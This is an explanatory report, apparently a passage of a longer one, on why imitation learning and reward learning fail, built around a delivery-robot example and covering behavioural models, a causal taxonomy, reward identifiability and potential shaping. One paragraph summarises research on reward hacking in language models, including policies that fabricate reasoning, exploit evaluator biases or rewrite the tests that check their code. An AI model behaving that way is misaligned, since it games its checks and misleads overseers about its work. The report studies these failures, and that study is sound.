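# Why reward learning and imitation learning fail in different ways: a taxonomy of difficulties in learning from humans

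## How machines learn goals and behaviour from people

In learning from humans, a machine learning system takes its behaviour, or the goal behind that behaviour, from human data. The two main families of method are imitation learning, which copies what people do, and reward learning, which estimates what people want as a numerical score for outcomes and then looks for behaviour that scores highly. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a suite of small diagnostic tasks, uses "learning from humans" as the term for both.

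Reward learning and imitation learning both exist because goals are hard to write down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. Its goal would have to be a function of its sensor readings, but nobody knows quite which function, and a rough attempt often produces a robot that satisfies the formula without doing what the person wanted. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) notes that even pushing a peg into a hole needs a non-trivial formula if the input is camera pixels. Yet most people can demonstrate the peg task, and anyone can judge whether an egg has been scrambled, so machines can learn from demonstrations and judgements instead.

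The same flaw in the human data can harm imitation learning and reward learning quite differently. An imitator tends to copy its teacher's mistakes, and its behaviour drifts in situations the teacher never demonstrated. A reward learner can infer the wrong goal and then pursue it competently.

### A robot with two routes

Suppose a shopkeeper wants a robot to carry parcels to a customer's house. The robot can reach the door in two steps by crossing the customer's flower bed, or in four by keeping to the pavement.

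Researchers usually describe such a task as a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step decisions in which the next situation depends only on the present one and on what the agent does now. The *state* is the present situation (here, where the robot stands) and the *action* is what the robot does in it. The *reward* is a number for taking that action in that state. Say the shopkeeper's numbers are −1 for every step, because time costs her money, −5 for treading on the flowers, and +10 when the parcel arrives. The *return* of a trip is the sum of its rewards:

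- short route: (−1 − 5) + (−1 + 10) = 3
- long route: −1 − 1 − 1 + (−1 + 10) = 6

So the pavement scores 3 points higher. The *horizon* is the number of steps in one episode, here at most four, and a *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one episode. Many papers also shrink later rewards by a discount factor, which the example ignores. The same terms apply to a chatbot, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next word or piece of a word.

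A *policy* is the rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of actions, in each state. Its value is its average return. A policy that crosses the flower bed on one trip in five has a value of 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 3 = 5.4. *Regret* is how far a policy's value falls below that of a reference policy. The best policy always takes the pavement and has a value of 6, so the regret against it is 0.6. Theorists of imitation usually measure regret against the teacher's policy instead. If the teacher also crosses the flower bed on one trip in five, the regret is zero.

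The −1, −5 and +10 make up the *true reward*, which the robot never sees. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) models this as a game in which the human and the robot both earn the human's reward, but the robot doesn't initially know what that reward is.

### Copying the behaviour

Behavioural cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, treats imitation as supervised prediction, like labelling photographs. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) calls it the dominant way to learn from a fixed set of demonstrations.

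1. Record a person doing the task, as pairs of state and action.
2. Choose a family of candidate policies, for instance all the settings of a particular neural network.
3. Pick the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable. Equivalently, minimise the log loss, −Σ ln π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to the recorded action a in the recorded state s.
4. Run that policy.

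Suppose the shopkeeper makes the trip herself ten times. She takes the pavement eight times and, in a hurry, cuts across the flowers twice. The only real choice is at the shop door. If the policy takes the pavement from there with probability p, the log loss is −8 ln p − 2 ln(1 − p). The loss is 6.93 at p = 0.5, 5.00 at p = 0.8, and infinite at p = 1, where the policy gives zero probability to two trips she made. It is lowest at p = 0.8, so the cloned robot tramples the flowers on one trip in five, as she did, and earns her 5.4.

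The choice of loss affects whether an imitator inherits its teacher's mistakes. The most basic version of cloning that Foster and colleagues describe counts how often the policy's action differs from the teacher's. If the robot must also pick a single action per state, minimising this loss makes it copy the shopkeeper's most common action. It therefore always takes the pavement and does better than the shopkeeper, who occasionally lapses. "Imitators inherit mistakes" is still a good rule of thumb, but it holds most strictly for a policy that matches the teacher's probabilities.

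Neither the procedure nor the demonstrations include rewards, and Foster and colleagues stress that the teacher can be any policy, good or bad. Their main guarantees assume that the chosen family of policies contains the teacher's. If it does, a learner with enough data gets close to the teacher's return, whether that return is high or low. Cloning also doesn't teach the robot what to do in states the shopkeeper never visited, where one error can lead to another.

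### Inferring the goal

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define a reward-learning problem as a pair. One half is feedback that carries information about an unknown target reward. The other half is an application, the thing somebody wants to do with the reward afterwards, which is usually to find a good policy. In that usual case the procedure runs:

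1. Collect human data, such as demonstrations, comparisons or ratings.
2. Adopt a behavioural model, an assumption about how a person's reward leads to the person's actions or judgements.
3. Find a reward under which, given that assumption, the data are probable. This is the learned reward.
4. Hand the learned reward to a planner, which works out a good policy from a known map of the environment, or to a reinforcement learning algorithm, which finds one by trial and error.
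5. Run that policy.

Learning a reward from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), because ordinary reinforcement learning goes from a reward to behaviour and IRL goes from behaviour to a reward. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) gave early algorithms for cases where the observed behaviour is optimal. Learning a reward from comparisons is usually called preference-based reinforcement learning or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) treats RLHF as the broader label, which also covers ratings, corrections and plain language.

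Imitation learning and reward learning overlap. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng infer a reward mainly to find a good policy. They guarantee that this policy performs close to the expert as measured by the expert's own reward, even though the algorithm may never recover that reward. Lazzati and Metelli list imitation as one of several applications of reward learning. The clearest contrast is between behavioural cloning, which never estimates a goal, and a system that estimates one and then maximises it.

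### Two models of human choice

A trip across the flower bed could mean that the shopkeeper does not care about flowers, or that she cares but was late. Step 2 is needed because the trip alone does not show which is true. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, name the three most common assumptions in IRL: people act optimally, they are Boltzmann-rational, or they maximise causal entropy.

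Optimality is the strictest of the three. An optimal shopkeeper who sometimes takes each route must value them equally, so her two lapses would force the learner to conclude that she is indifferent between them. Boltzmann choice leaves room for mistakes:

P(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′))

Here Q(s, a) is the return a person can expect after taking action a in state s and acting well from then on, and the sum runs over all the available actions a′. The number β measures how rational the person is. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always picking the best option. When β is above 0, she makes a mistake less often the more return it would lose her. For the two routes, worth 6 and 3, a shopkeeper with β = 1 takes the pavement with probability e⁶ / (e⁶ + e³) = 95.3%. A less rational shopkeeper with β = 0.462 takes it 80% of the time.

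Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, observe that psychologists and economists use this model widely. They also derive it as the least committal (maximum-entropy) distribution for somebody whose choices fall short of the best by a fixed amount on average.

To learn a reward, the robot uses the formula in reverse, inferring the reward from the shopkeeper's choices. Suppose it already knows the step cost and the delivery bonus and lacks only the flower-bed penalty, w. The short route through the flower bed is then worth 8 − w and the long route along the pavement is worth 6, a difference of w − 2 in favour of the pavement. In the ten recorded trips, she took the pavement eight times and the flower bed twice, so β(w − 2) = ln 4 = 1.386. With β = 0.462, this gives w = 5, the same penalty the shopkeeper uses. A planner with that penalty always takes the pavement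 and earns 6 per trip, while she averaged 5.4.

A learner can also consider several candidate rewards and update the probability of each by Bayes' rule, as Jeon and colleagues describe. Suppose the robot initially considers w = 5 and w = 0 equally likely. A shopkeeper with β = 0.462 takes the pavement 80% of the time if w = 5 and 28% of the time if w = 0, so observing one pavement trip raises the probability of w = 5 from 50% to 74%, and a second raises it to 89%. In realistic tasks the full calculation is often intractable, and most work approximates it or uses only the single best-fitting reward.

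The causal entropy model, which Gleave and Toyer call the most popular formulation of IRL, describes a person who maximises return plus a bonus for randomising between actions. In the flower bed example, the algorithm starts with w = 0 and finds the policy that is best for that reward plus the bonus, weighted to match β = 0.462. This policy crosses the flower bed on 72% of trips, while the shopkeeper crossed on 20%. The algorithm then raises the penalty a little and solves for the policy again, repeating this until the two rates agree at w = 5. The Boltzmann model gives the same answer here because there is only one decision to make. Gleave and Toyer note that the bonus is useful in practice because even a clumsy demonstration is possible under the model, since it can always count as a random slip.

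The details of the model matter when the environment is partly random. Some IRL algorithms give each whole trajectory a probability proportional to the exponential of its return. Freire and colleagues built a task called RiskyPath to show the problem with this. A safe two-step path leads to a goal worth 1, while a shortcut leads with equal chances to the goal or to a state worth −100, so the shortcut is far worse on average. But a model that scores whole trajectories treats the shortcut's lucky outcome as something a person could choose, and an algorithm built on it may wrongly infer that the reward favours the gamble. Scoring actions by their expected consequences, as the formula with Q does, avoids this error.

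Comparisons need a model as well. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised for estimating scores from pairwise preferences:

P(trajectory 1 preferred to trajectory 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁))

where R₁ and R₂ are the two returns. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess, in which the gap between two players' points predicts who wins. If the shopkeeper watches a film of each route, the gap of 3 predicts that she prefers the pavement 95.3% of the time. That is the Boltzmann figure for β = 1, and no accident. Jeon and colleagues treat a comparison as a Boltzmann choice from a set of two, and a demonstration as a Boltzmann choice from the set of everything the person could have done. (Bradley-Terry has no visible β because the scale of the reward absorbs it.)

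The robot fits w as before. If its current guess is w = 0, it predicts only a 12% chance that the shopkeeper will prefer the pavement, and its log loss is 2.13 each time she does. At w = 5, the loss for the same answer is 0.05. If she prefers the pavement in nineteen of twenty such comparisons, the best fit satisfies w − 2 = ln 19, or w = 4.94. The fit determines only the difference between the two routes' rewards, so adding 100 points to both would change no prediction. This is the mildest case of several rewards fitting the same data.

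Christiano and colleagues scaled this method up to Atari games and simulated robots, with three processes running at once. A policy acts and improves by reinforcement learning on the current learned reward. People compare pairs of one- to two-second clips of its behaviour. A neural network learns the reward from all the comparisons so far. They also had to judge how often people err, and assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, reasoning that human error does not vanish when the right answer is obvious. This assumption lowers the 95.3% above to 90.7% and caps the prediction at 95%, however large the gap in reward.

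Demonstrations and comparisons also carry different information. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a grid world where a robot must reach a goal near a rug that it might walk on or dirty. When a person compares two paths that both end at the goal, their answer gives information about the rug but not about the goal. A demonstration gives more information because the person also passed over all the paths that never reach the goal.

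### From what a person wants to what a machine does

All these methods sit on one chain:

what the person wants → what the person does or says → the recorded data → the learned object → behaviour in use

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) describes a person as a reward together with a *planner*. The planner is the first arrow, which turns the reward into a policy and includes the person's skill, haste and bias. The shopkeeper values the flowers at 5 points, but because of her planner she walks through them on two trips out of ten. The second arrow can also lose information, since the robot's log might show where she walked but not that she was late.

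Behavioural cloning learns a policy directly from the data, and that policy is then used as it is. The method does not infer what the shopkeeper wanted, so a wrong model of how she plans cannot mislead it. Reward learning first infers a reward from her behaviour, which requires a model of how her behaviour follows from what she wants. The system then acts by optimising that reward, possibly in situations where nobody collected any data.

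The example shows how an error in the backward step can lead the robot to choose the wrong route. If the robot had assumed β = 1, it would have inferred a penalty of 3.39 from the same ten trips, instead of 5. On the original street this error is harmless, because the robot still prefers the pavement. But suppose roadworks stretch the pavement route to six steps. Under the shopkeeper's true reward, the pavement is now worth 4, which is still better than the flower bed at 3. The robot with the wrong β values the short cut at 4.61, so it goes through the flowers on every trip, which the shopkeeper never did in any week. A clone that chooses at the shop door, without information about the roadworks, still takes the short cut on only one trip in five. It earns 3.8 on average, against 3 for the reward learner.

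### Why learn a reward at all

Inferring goals carries extra risk, so researchers need a reason to do it. Mindermann and Armstrong list the cases in which researchers prefer learning a reward to copying a policy: when the system must outperform humans, transfer to new environments, or be interpretable.

Outperforming the teacher is the most ambitious of these. A policy that matches the shopkeeper's habits earns what she earns, while a planner with her reward can do better. Inferring a reward does not guarantee this improvement, however. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) argue in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* that IRL typically looks for a reward that makes the demonstrator appear nearly optimal, which leaves little room to improve on her. Their algorithm instead learns from demonstrations ranked from worst to best, so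 that the reward can extrapolate beyond the best one. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) shows that, roughly, a policy will beat the teacher if she is far enough from optimal, the error in the learned reward is small, and the policy visits much the same states as the optimal one.

The older reason for learning a reward function is that it transfers to new situations. *Learning from humans*, in The Gradient, quotes Ng and Russell, who called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". If the roadworks grow until the pavement route takes nine steps, that route is worth 1 and even the shopkeeper would rather sacrifice the flowers. A robot with her reward function and an up-to-date map works this out on its own, whereas the clone still takes the long way round on four trips in five.

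The last motive is that judging can be easier than doing. Nobody can demonstrate a backflip with the body of a simulated one-legged robot, but most people can say which of two attempts looks more like one. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train machines on such tasks, and they report training novel behaviours, including a backflip, with about an hour of human feedback. Kaufmann and colleagues add that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine, even when they are able to. The shopkeeper, for example, can compare two films at her leisure, without the hurry that might affect her own demonstration.

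## Ways of classifying the failures

A delivery robot may trample flowers because its teacher taught it badly, because it inferred the wrong goal, or because nobody had shown it the street it was on. Researchers have proposed several ways to classify such failures, but most cover only reward learning or only imitation learning.

### Sorting by stage of training

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) sorts the problems of RLHF by whether they arise in collecting the feedback, fitting the reward model, or training the policy. A small fourth group covers problems that come from training the reward model and the policy together. The paper also marks each problem as tractable or fundamental, where overcoming a fundamental problem would require a method that is no longer RLHF.

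Casper and colleagues list 23 problems and class 13 as tractable and 10 as fundamental. Careless mistakes by raters count as tractable because better working conditions and checks would reduce them, while people's inability to judge very hard tasks counts as fundamental. The reward model has the highest share of fundamental problems, four out of five, compared with two out of six for the policy. Casper and colleagues call the boundary between the two classes soft and describe five of their classifications as marginal. They also concede that one problem they class as fundamental, that a single reward cannot represent a diverse society, is a limit of AI alignment in general.

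A list by stage works well as a checklist, but the same cause can appear at several stages. Casper and colleagues explain poor generalisation in reward models and in policies almost word for word the same way: a finite sample cannot represent endless possible situations, and real use always differs from training. A single stage can also include unrelated causes, as the feedback stage does with bored raters and raters who watched a robot hand in flat images and could not tell whether it was reaching for the object or just blocking their view of it. Much of the list also does not apply to behavioural cloning.

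Kaufmann and colleagues also organise their survey by component, and they leave out imitation learning. They list four difficulties of IRL, but the list mixes causes with effects. One difficulty is that demonstrations fail to determine a unique reward, which is a cause. Another is that IRL struggles to outperform the demonstrator, an effect that several different causes could produce.

### Sorting by what is wrong with the reward

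*Failure Modes of Learning Reward Models for LLMs and Other Sequence Models* (Pitis, 2023) uses just three categories: model misspecification, ambiguous preferences and reward misgeneralization. This workshop paper comes closer to classifying failures by cause, though Pitis calls it preliminary and expects that he missed several points.

His "ambiguous preferences" are easy to misread, because the ambiguity is about what the person is judging. In 2024 notes on the paper, a reader retells an example from poker. A player with a seven and a two, about the worst starting hand, beats a pair of aces after both players have bet heavily before the shared cards come out. A reward model based on outcomes scores the winner's play higher, while a sensible judge prefers the decision to bet on the aces. In the scheme below, a learner that is wrong about what the person is judging has a wrong behavioural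 model, and "ambiguity" covers only cases where several rewards or policies fit the same data.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) sorts wrong rewards by the form of the error, using nine deliberately flawed rewards in four simulated environments. A misweighted reward includes the right concerns in the wrong proportions, as when the robot set the flower-bed penalty at 3.39 instead of 5. A reward with an ontological error uses a different measure for the same concept, and a reward with a scope error measures the right thing over too small a domain. These categories are useful for describing a wrong reward once somebody has found it, but they don't explain how a learner would come to make the error, because the researchers built the errors themselves.

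*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts language model failures by what the policy exploits. The policy can inflate surface features such as length, fabricate reasoning that ends in the right answer, exploit the evaluator's biases, or tamper with the environment, for instance by rewriting the tests that check its code. The paper attributes all four to the same causes: training reduces complex human goals to a simple score, optimisation finds where that score is wrong, and the policy and evaluator adapt to each other.

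Wang and colleagues leave out imitation, and some failures of reward learning fit none of their four levels. For example, the robot that assumed the wrong β misjudged how much the shopkeeper cared, but it didn't exploit a surface feature or an evaluator.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) sorts failures by the source of the reward instead. Evaluators trained on human judgements may misrepresent those judgements, while rewards that come from the model itself can reinforce its mistakes.

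### Classifications of imitation, and of both approaches

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives the most useful scheme for diagnosing failures in imitation learning. It classifies problems by whether any policy the learner considers can reproduce the expert, and whether the expert visits every state the learner will reach.

- In the "easy" regime some candidate policy matches the expert, and the remedy is more data and a broad enough family of policies.
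- In the "Goldilocks" regime no candidate matches, but the expert visits every state at least occasionally. Stored demonstrations plus a simulator are then enough.
- In the "hard" regime no candidate matches and the expert never visits some states, so the learner has to keep consulting the expert.

Spencer and colleagues give a remedy for each class of failure, while the schemes for reward learning mostly do not. But Spencer and colleagues measure success against the expert, so a mistake the clone shares with the expert does not count as a failure.

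*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, separates errors in fitting the recorded actions, errors from averaging distinct strategies, and shift that the policy causes. Averaging causes an error when, for example, half the demonstrators pass a tree on the left and half on the right, because the average path goes into the tree.

Among recent surveys, *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) covers both cloning and IRL, but it classifies methods rather than failures. It sorts them by whether the data include the expert's actions and by whether the learner tries to learn how the expert behaves or why. This helps someone choose an algorithm for the data at hand, but is less help in diagnosing why a robot failed. Freire and colleagues also cover both approaches, using small tasks that each isolate one difficulty. *The Theoretical Reward Learning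 Research Agenda* still lists as an open question whether researchers can identify and characterise distinct failure modes.

Comparison is harder because the same word is used for different problems. Skalse and Abate use "misspecification" to mean a wrong model of how people choose. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* uses it to mean that the reward itself is wrong. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, by Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), uses it to mean that the learner cannot copy the expert everywhere, perhaps because a robot's senses or body differ from a person's.

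### Six causes and five tests

Sorting by cause has the advantage that the remedy usually depends on the cause. The scheme used here has six:

- Ambiguous data: several rewards, or several policies, fit equally well however much data there is.
- A wrong behavioural model: the learner has a false assumption about how people's wants lead to their choices.
- Poor data: the teacher makes mistakes, or raters answer carelessly.
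- Uncovered states: the learner ends up where nobody demonstrated or judged anything.
- Optimisation of an imperfect reward: the learned reward is roughly right on the data, and the search for a high score finds behaviour for which it is wrong.
- Differences between teacher and learner: one of them can see or do something that the other cannot.

Two of the six causes, a wrong behavioural model and optimising an imperfect reward, can harm only a reward learner, while the other four can also harm a clone.

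Five questions, each about a single change to the set-up, help to tell the causes apart. Would the failure disappear with unlimited data of the same kind, with on-policy data (data from the states the learner reaches), with a flawless teacher, or with a more expressive model? Would stronger optimisation make it worse?

Nobody has unlimited data, so in practice the test is to double the data a few times and see whether the failure shrinks. The added data must be of the same kind as the original. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) treats comparisons as extra constraints on the rewards that demonstrations allow, so a few comparisons may settle what many more demonstrations would leave open. Researchers usually test whether expressiveness is the problem by trying a bigger model. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) reports that within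 one series of models the larger version scores much like the smaller one, and traces the remaining gaps to causes such as training data that contain mostly successes.

The table is this report's own synthesis, and its verdicts describe the typical case.

| Cause | Cured by unlimited data of the same kind? | By on-policy data? | By a flawless teacher? | By a more expressive model? | Worse under stronger optimisation? |
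|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous data | No | Sometimes | No | No | Can be |
| Wrong behavioural model | No | Rarely | Only if the model expects one | Only a better model of the human | Can be |
| Poor data | Clone: no. Reward learner: if errors are random | No | Yes | No | Can be |
| Uncovered states | Clone: if it can match the teacher. Otherwise no | Yes | No | Sometimes, for a clone | Often |
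| Optimisation of an imperfect reward | Rarely | Mostly, if repeated | No | Not reliably | Yes, after early gains |
| Differences between teacher and learner | No | Partly | No | Only if model size is the limit | Can be |

A flawless teacher can mislead a learner whose behavioural model wrongly expects mistakes. If the shopkeeper took the pavement on ten trips out of ten, the best-fitting flower-bed penalty for the robot that assumes Boltzmann choice would grow without limit. The robot would then refuse to cross the flowers even when the detour had become absurdly long.

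The last column is the least useful for telling the causes apart, because optimising harder for any wrong reward may do more damage. Overoptimisation has a more specific pattern, in which the true reward rises at first, then falls while the learned reward keeps rising.

### A robot that clips corners

Suppose a robot trained to imitate the shopkeeper brushes the corner of a garden wall on 12 trips in 100. Someone watching from across the street could not tell which of two things caused this. The shopkeeper may clip the wall herself when she is in a hurry, and the robot has copied her (poor data). Or she may never go near the wall, but small steering errors take the robot close to it, where she has never shown it how to get clear (uncovered states).

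The shopkeeper can tell the causes apart by recording the trips again, slowly, without touching the wall. If the retrained clone almost stops clipping the wall, it had learned her habit. If it still clips the wall on 11 trips in 100, her habit was not the main cause, and the careful recordings probably didn't help because none of them begins with the robot too near the wall. She can then stop the robot wherever it strays and mark the correct steering. If retraining on these corrections lowers the rate to 1 in 100, the problem was probably poor coverage.

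The order of the two experiments matters. A person who marks steering at a desk isn't in a hurry, so on-policy labels may improve both the teacher's steering and the coverage. If the shopkeeper tried on-policy labels first and the clipping stopped, she wouldn't know which improvement was responsible.

A third possible cause is that the robot is wider than she is. These experiments would miss it because the results would look the same as for uncovered states. Careful recordings won't help, but her corrections might, because she can see how wide the robot is. An easy extra check is to steer the robot exactly along one of her recorded paths. If it still clips the wall, the problem is its body.

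Diagnosing a reward learner's failure starts with the learned reward. *SOLE-R1* (2026), a study of robots that learn from the scores of a video-and-language model, compares perceived success with true success. When perceived success is high but true success is low, the robot has found behaviour that the reward wrongly favours. When both are low, the reward mostly scores the failure correctly but is too flat or noisy for the robot to learn anything better. General-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini mainly failed in the first way, and the purpose-built SOLE-R1 model more often failed in the second.

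If the learned reward favours the clipped corner, earlier versions of the policy can help identify the cause. Suppose the robot clipped the corner on 20 trips in 100 early in training, then on 4, then on 12, while its learned reward rose throughout. That looks like overoptimisation, and new comparisons of its current trips should bring the rate down. If the cause is instead a wrong model of how the shopkeeper makes her choices, that model will also distort what the robot learns from the new comparisons, and the clipping will probably continue.

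### Where the causes overlap

Ambiguity often stays hidden until the learner encounters new inputs. Eisenstein, Berant and colleagues, in *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment*, found that reward models with similar performance on the training distribution can diverge on the outputs of a policy trained against them. This failure requires both ambiguous data and new outputs, because the data fit several rewards and the differences between them had no effect until the policy changed. The table therefore lists "sometimes" for whether on-policy data helps with ambiguity, since new states help if the remaining candidate rewards disagree on them.

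Uncovered states and overoptimisation are harder still to tell apart. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* explains that plentiful data guarantee an accurate reward only where the data are dense, and optimisation can push the policy into regions where they are sparse. In *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), which trains a network to infer rewards from behaviour, gaps in the training states sometimes led to rewards that a policy could exploit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats both problems as a single "reward-model generalization gap", the difference between how well a reward model predicts preferences on the training distribution and on the optimised policy's distribution. They are still worth separating by what took the learner into unfamiliar states. If a fixed policy fails because the road has been dug up, the problem is an uncovered state. It is overoptimisation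 if the road is unchanged and the search for reward led the robot off it, in which case weaker optimisation would have helped.

A difference between teacher and learner can also create ambiguity. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) considers experts who act on context that the recorded data leave out. If the mix of contexts the learner faces in use differs from the mix in the data, and the context does not affect how states follow one another, the learner cannot in general use the data for imitation. If the context does not affect the reward, the problem can be solved efficiently.

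Researchers disagree about what causes one well-known symptom. A self-driving car that has learned from human drivers may brake once by mistake and then keep braking, because in its training data the previous action nearly always predicts the next one. De Haan and colleagues argued in 2019 that such a learner has misidentified the cause of the expert's actions. Spencer and colleagues reply that the learner could observe every relevant variable in those experiments, so the problem was limited data or a limited model, made worse by feedback from the learner's own actions. They argue that plain cloning would work with unlimited data covering every situation. They agree that if a cause of the expert's actions were hidden from the learner, the failure would persist however much data it had.

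## When the same data fit several goals or several policies

Researchers disagree about whether more data would fix the car that keeps braking, but they agree that more data about a person's behaviour would not be enough to identify the reward behind it. Someone who watched the shopkeeper forever, and knew exactly how often she takes each action in each state, could not work out her reward from that alone.

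Ng and Russell acknowledged this problem in 2000. The simplest case is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. Zero is therefore always a valid answer for a learner that only looks for a reward under which the demonstrations are optimal. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces this observation to Russell in 1998 and adds another trivial solution, which gives a positive reward to whatever the person did and zero to everything else.

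Ng and Russell's algorithm avoids the zero reward by choosing the reward that separates the demonstrated policy from the others as much as possible. This is a sensible way to break the tie, but the designer chose it, and the demonstrations give no evidence for it. The Boltzmann model also rules out the zero reward, because with that reward it would predict that the shopkeeper picks her route at random, but many other rewards remain possible.

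### Potential shaping

One family of changes moves reward from one point in a trip to another without affecting behaviour. Ng and colleagues described it in 1999 under the name potential shaping. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and replace the reward R(s, a, s′) for going from s to s′ by action a with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives one step later counts γ times as much.

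To see why the best policy stays the same, add up the extra terms along a trip through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with the matching term in the second, and each later pair of brackets cancels in the same way. After n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. On an endless trip γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero, and on a finite trip it is zero if the final state has a potential of zero. Every trip from the same start therefore loses exactly Φ(s₀), so the ranking of policies doesn't change. The argument doesn't depend on the dynamics (the rules for which state follows which), so it holds in any environment.

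Suppose the robot starts at the shop and can either go straight to the customer's house or stop at a depot for a second parcel and deliver both. The discount factor is 0.9, and the potentials are 2 for the shop, 10 for the depot and 0 for the house.

| | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Shop → house | 6 | 6 + 0.9 × 0 − 2 = 4 |
| Shop → depot | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 |
| Depot → house | 8 | 8 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −2 |
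| Return of the direct trip | 6 | 4 |
| Return of the depot trip | 0 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 | 7 + 0.9 × (−2) = 5.2 |

Both returns fall by 2, and the depot trip's return is still higher by 1.2. A Boltzmann shopkeeper with β = 1 would stop at the depot on 77% of trips under either reward. But the shopkeeper in one column wants parcels delivered, while the shopkeeper in the other enjoys visiting the depot and slightly dislikes delivering from it.

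### Which changes stay hidden

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which changes to the reward leave behaviour the same under each of the three common models. Environments with an element of chance allow a second kind of change, which they call S′-redistribution. If an action can lead to several outcomes, only its average reward affects the choice. So we can move reward from one outcome to another as long as the average stays the same, and outcomes that never happen can have any reward.

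Skalse and Abate prove that, for people who are Boltzmann-rational or who maximise causal entropy, two rewards produce the same behaviour if and only if they differ by some combination of shaping and redistribution. Much less can be inferred about the reward from an optimal person's behaviour, which stays the same under any change to the reward that keeps the same actions best in each state.

In the flower bed example, if the shopkeeper is optimal and always takes the pavement, her penalty for treading on the flowers could be any number above 2, and more trips would not narrow it down. When she lapsed on two trips in ten, the robot could work out from the rate of her lapses that the penalty was 5. A fallible teacher can therefore reveal more than a perfect one, provided the learner has the right model of how she errs.

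Cao and colleagues explain the size of the ambiguity by counting, for people who maximise causal entropy. With 100 states and 4 actions, a reward consists of 400 numbers. The probabilities in each state must sum to one, so the policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, which leaves 100 free, one for each state. Their first theorem identifies the free numbers as the value function v, the return (including the bonus for randomising) that the person can expect from each state onwards. Pick any v at all, and exactly one reward fits the policy π:

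r(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

where λ is the weight of the bonus and E[v(s′)] is the average of v over the states that may come next. The terms in v have the same form as potential shaping. Behaviour shows how attractive an action is overall, but not how much of the attraction is immediate and how much lies in what comes later.

### Does a learned reward transfer?

If the robot stays in the environment where the demonstrations took place, most of this ambiguity does no harm. Skalse and Abate show that when the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational or maximises causal entropy, every reward that fits her policy ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. When the demonstrator is optimal, every reward that fits has the same best policies as the true reward but may rank the others wrongly, which could matter if the search for a good policy stops early. Even this holds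 only if the demonstrations include every best action. If the shopkeeper picks one of several equally good actions and never shows the rest, a reward like zero can fit again.

The true and shaped rewards can favor different trips when the discount factor changes. Suppose deliveries become urgent and the robot has to plan with γ = 0.5. Under the true reward, the depot trip is now worth 4 and the direct trip 6, so the robot should go straight to the house. Under the shaped reward, the depot trip is worth 7 − 1 = 6 and the direct trip 4, so the robot goes to the depot. It loses 2 points of true reward, even though the shaped reward fitted all the demonstrations perfectly.

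A much smaller change in γ can have the same effect if the potentials are large. If the depot has a potential of −20 and the other two states have potentials of zero, the leg to the depot has a reward of −18 and the leg from it has a reward of 28. At γ = 0.9 the trip through the depot is worth 7.2, as before. At γ = 0.85 it is worth only 5.8, so the robot takes the direct route, which is worth 6. Under the true reward, the trip through the depot is still better, because it is worth 6.8.

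For changes in dynamics, Skalse and Abate give the example of a slippery grid. A robot that tries to step right lands directly right, up and right, or down and right, with equal chances, and the other directions work in the same way. Here are two rewards of the kind they describe:

- Reward A gives 3 for landing directly right, −3 for landing directly left, and 0 for anything else.
- Reward B gives −3 for landing directly right and 3 for landing directly left. It also gives 3 for either diagonal on the right and −3 for either diagonal on the left.

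Under both reward A and reward B, trying to go right on the slippery grid earns 1 on average, trying to go left earns −1, and trying to go up or down earns 0, so no demonstration there can distinguish them. But if the surface dries and every step goes where the robot intends, a robot with reward A goes right and a robot with reward B goes left.

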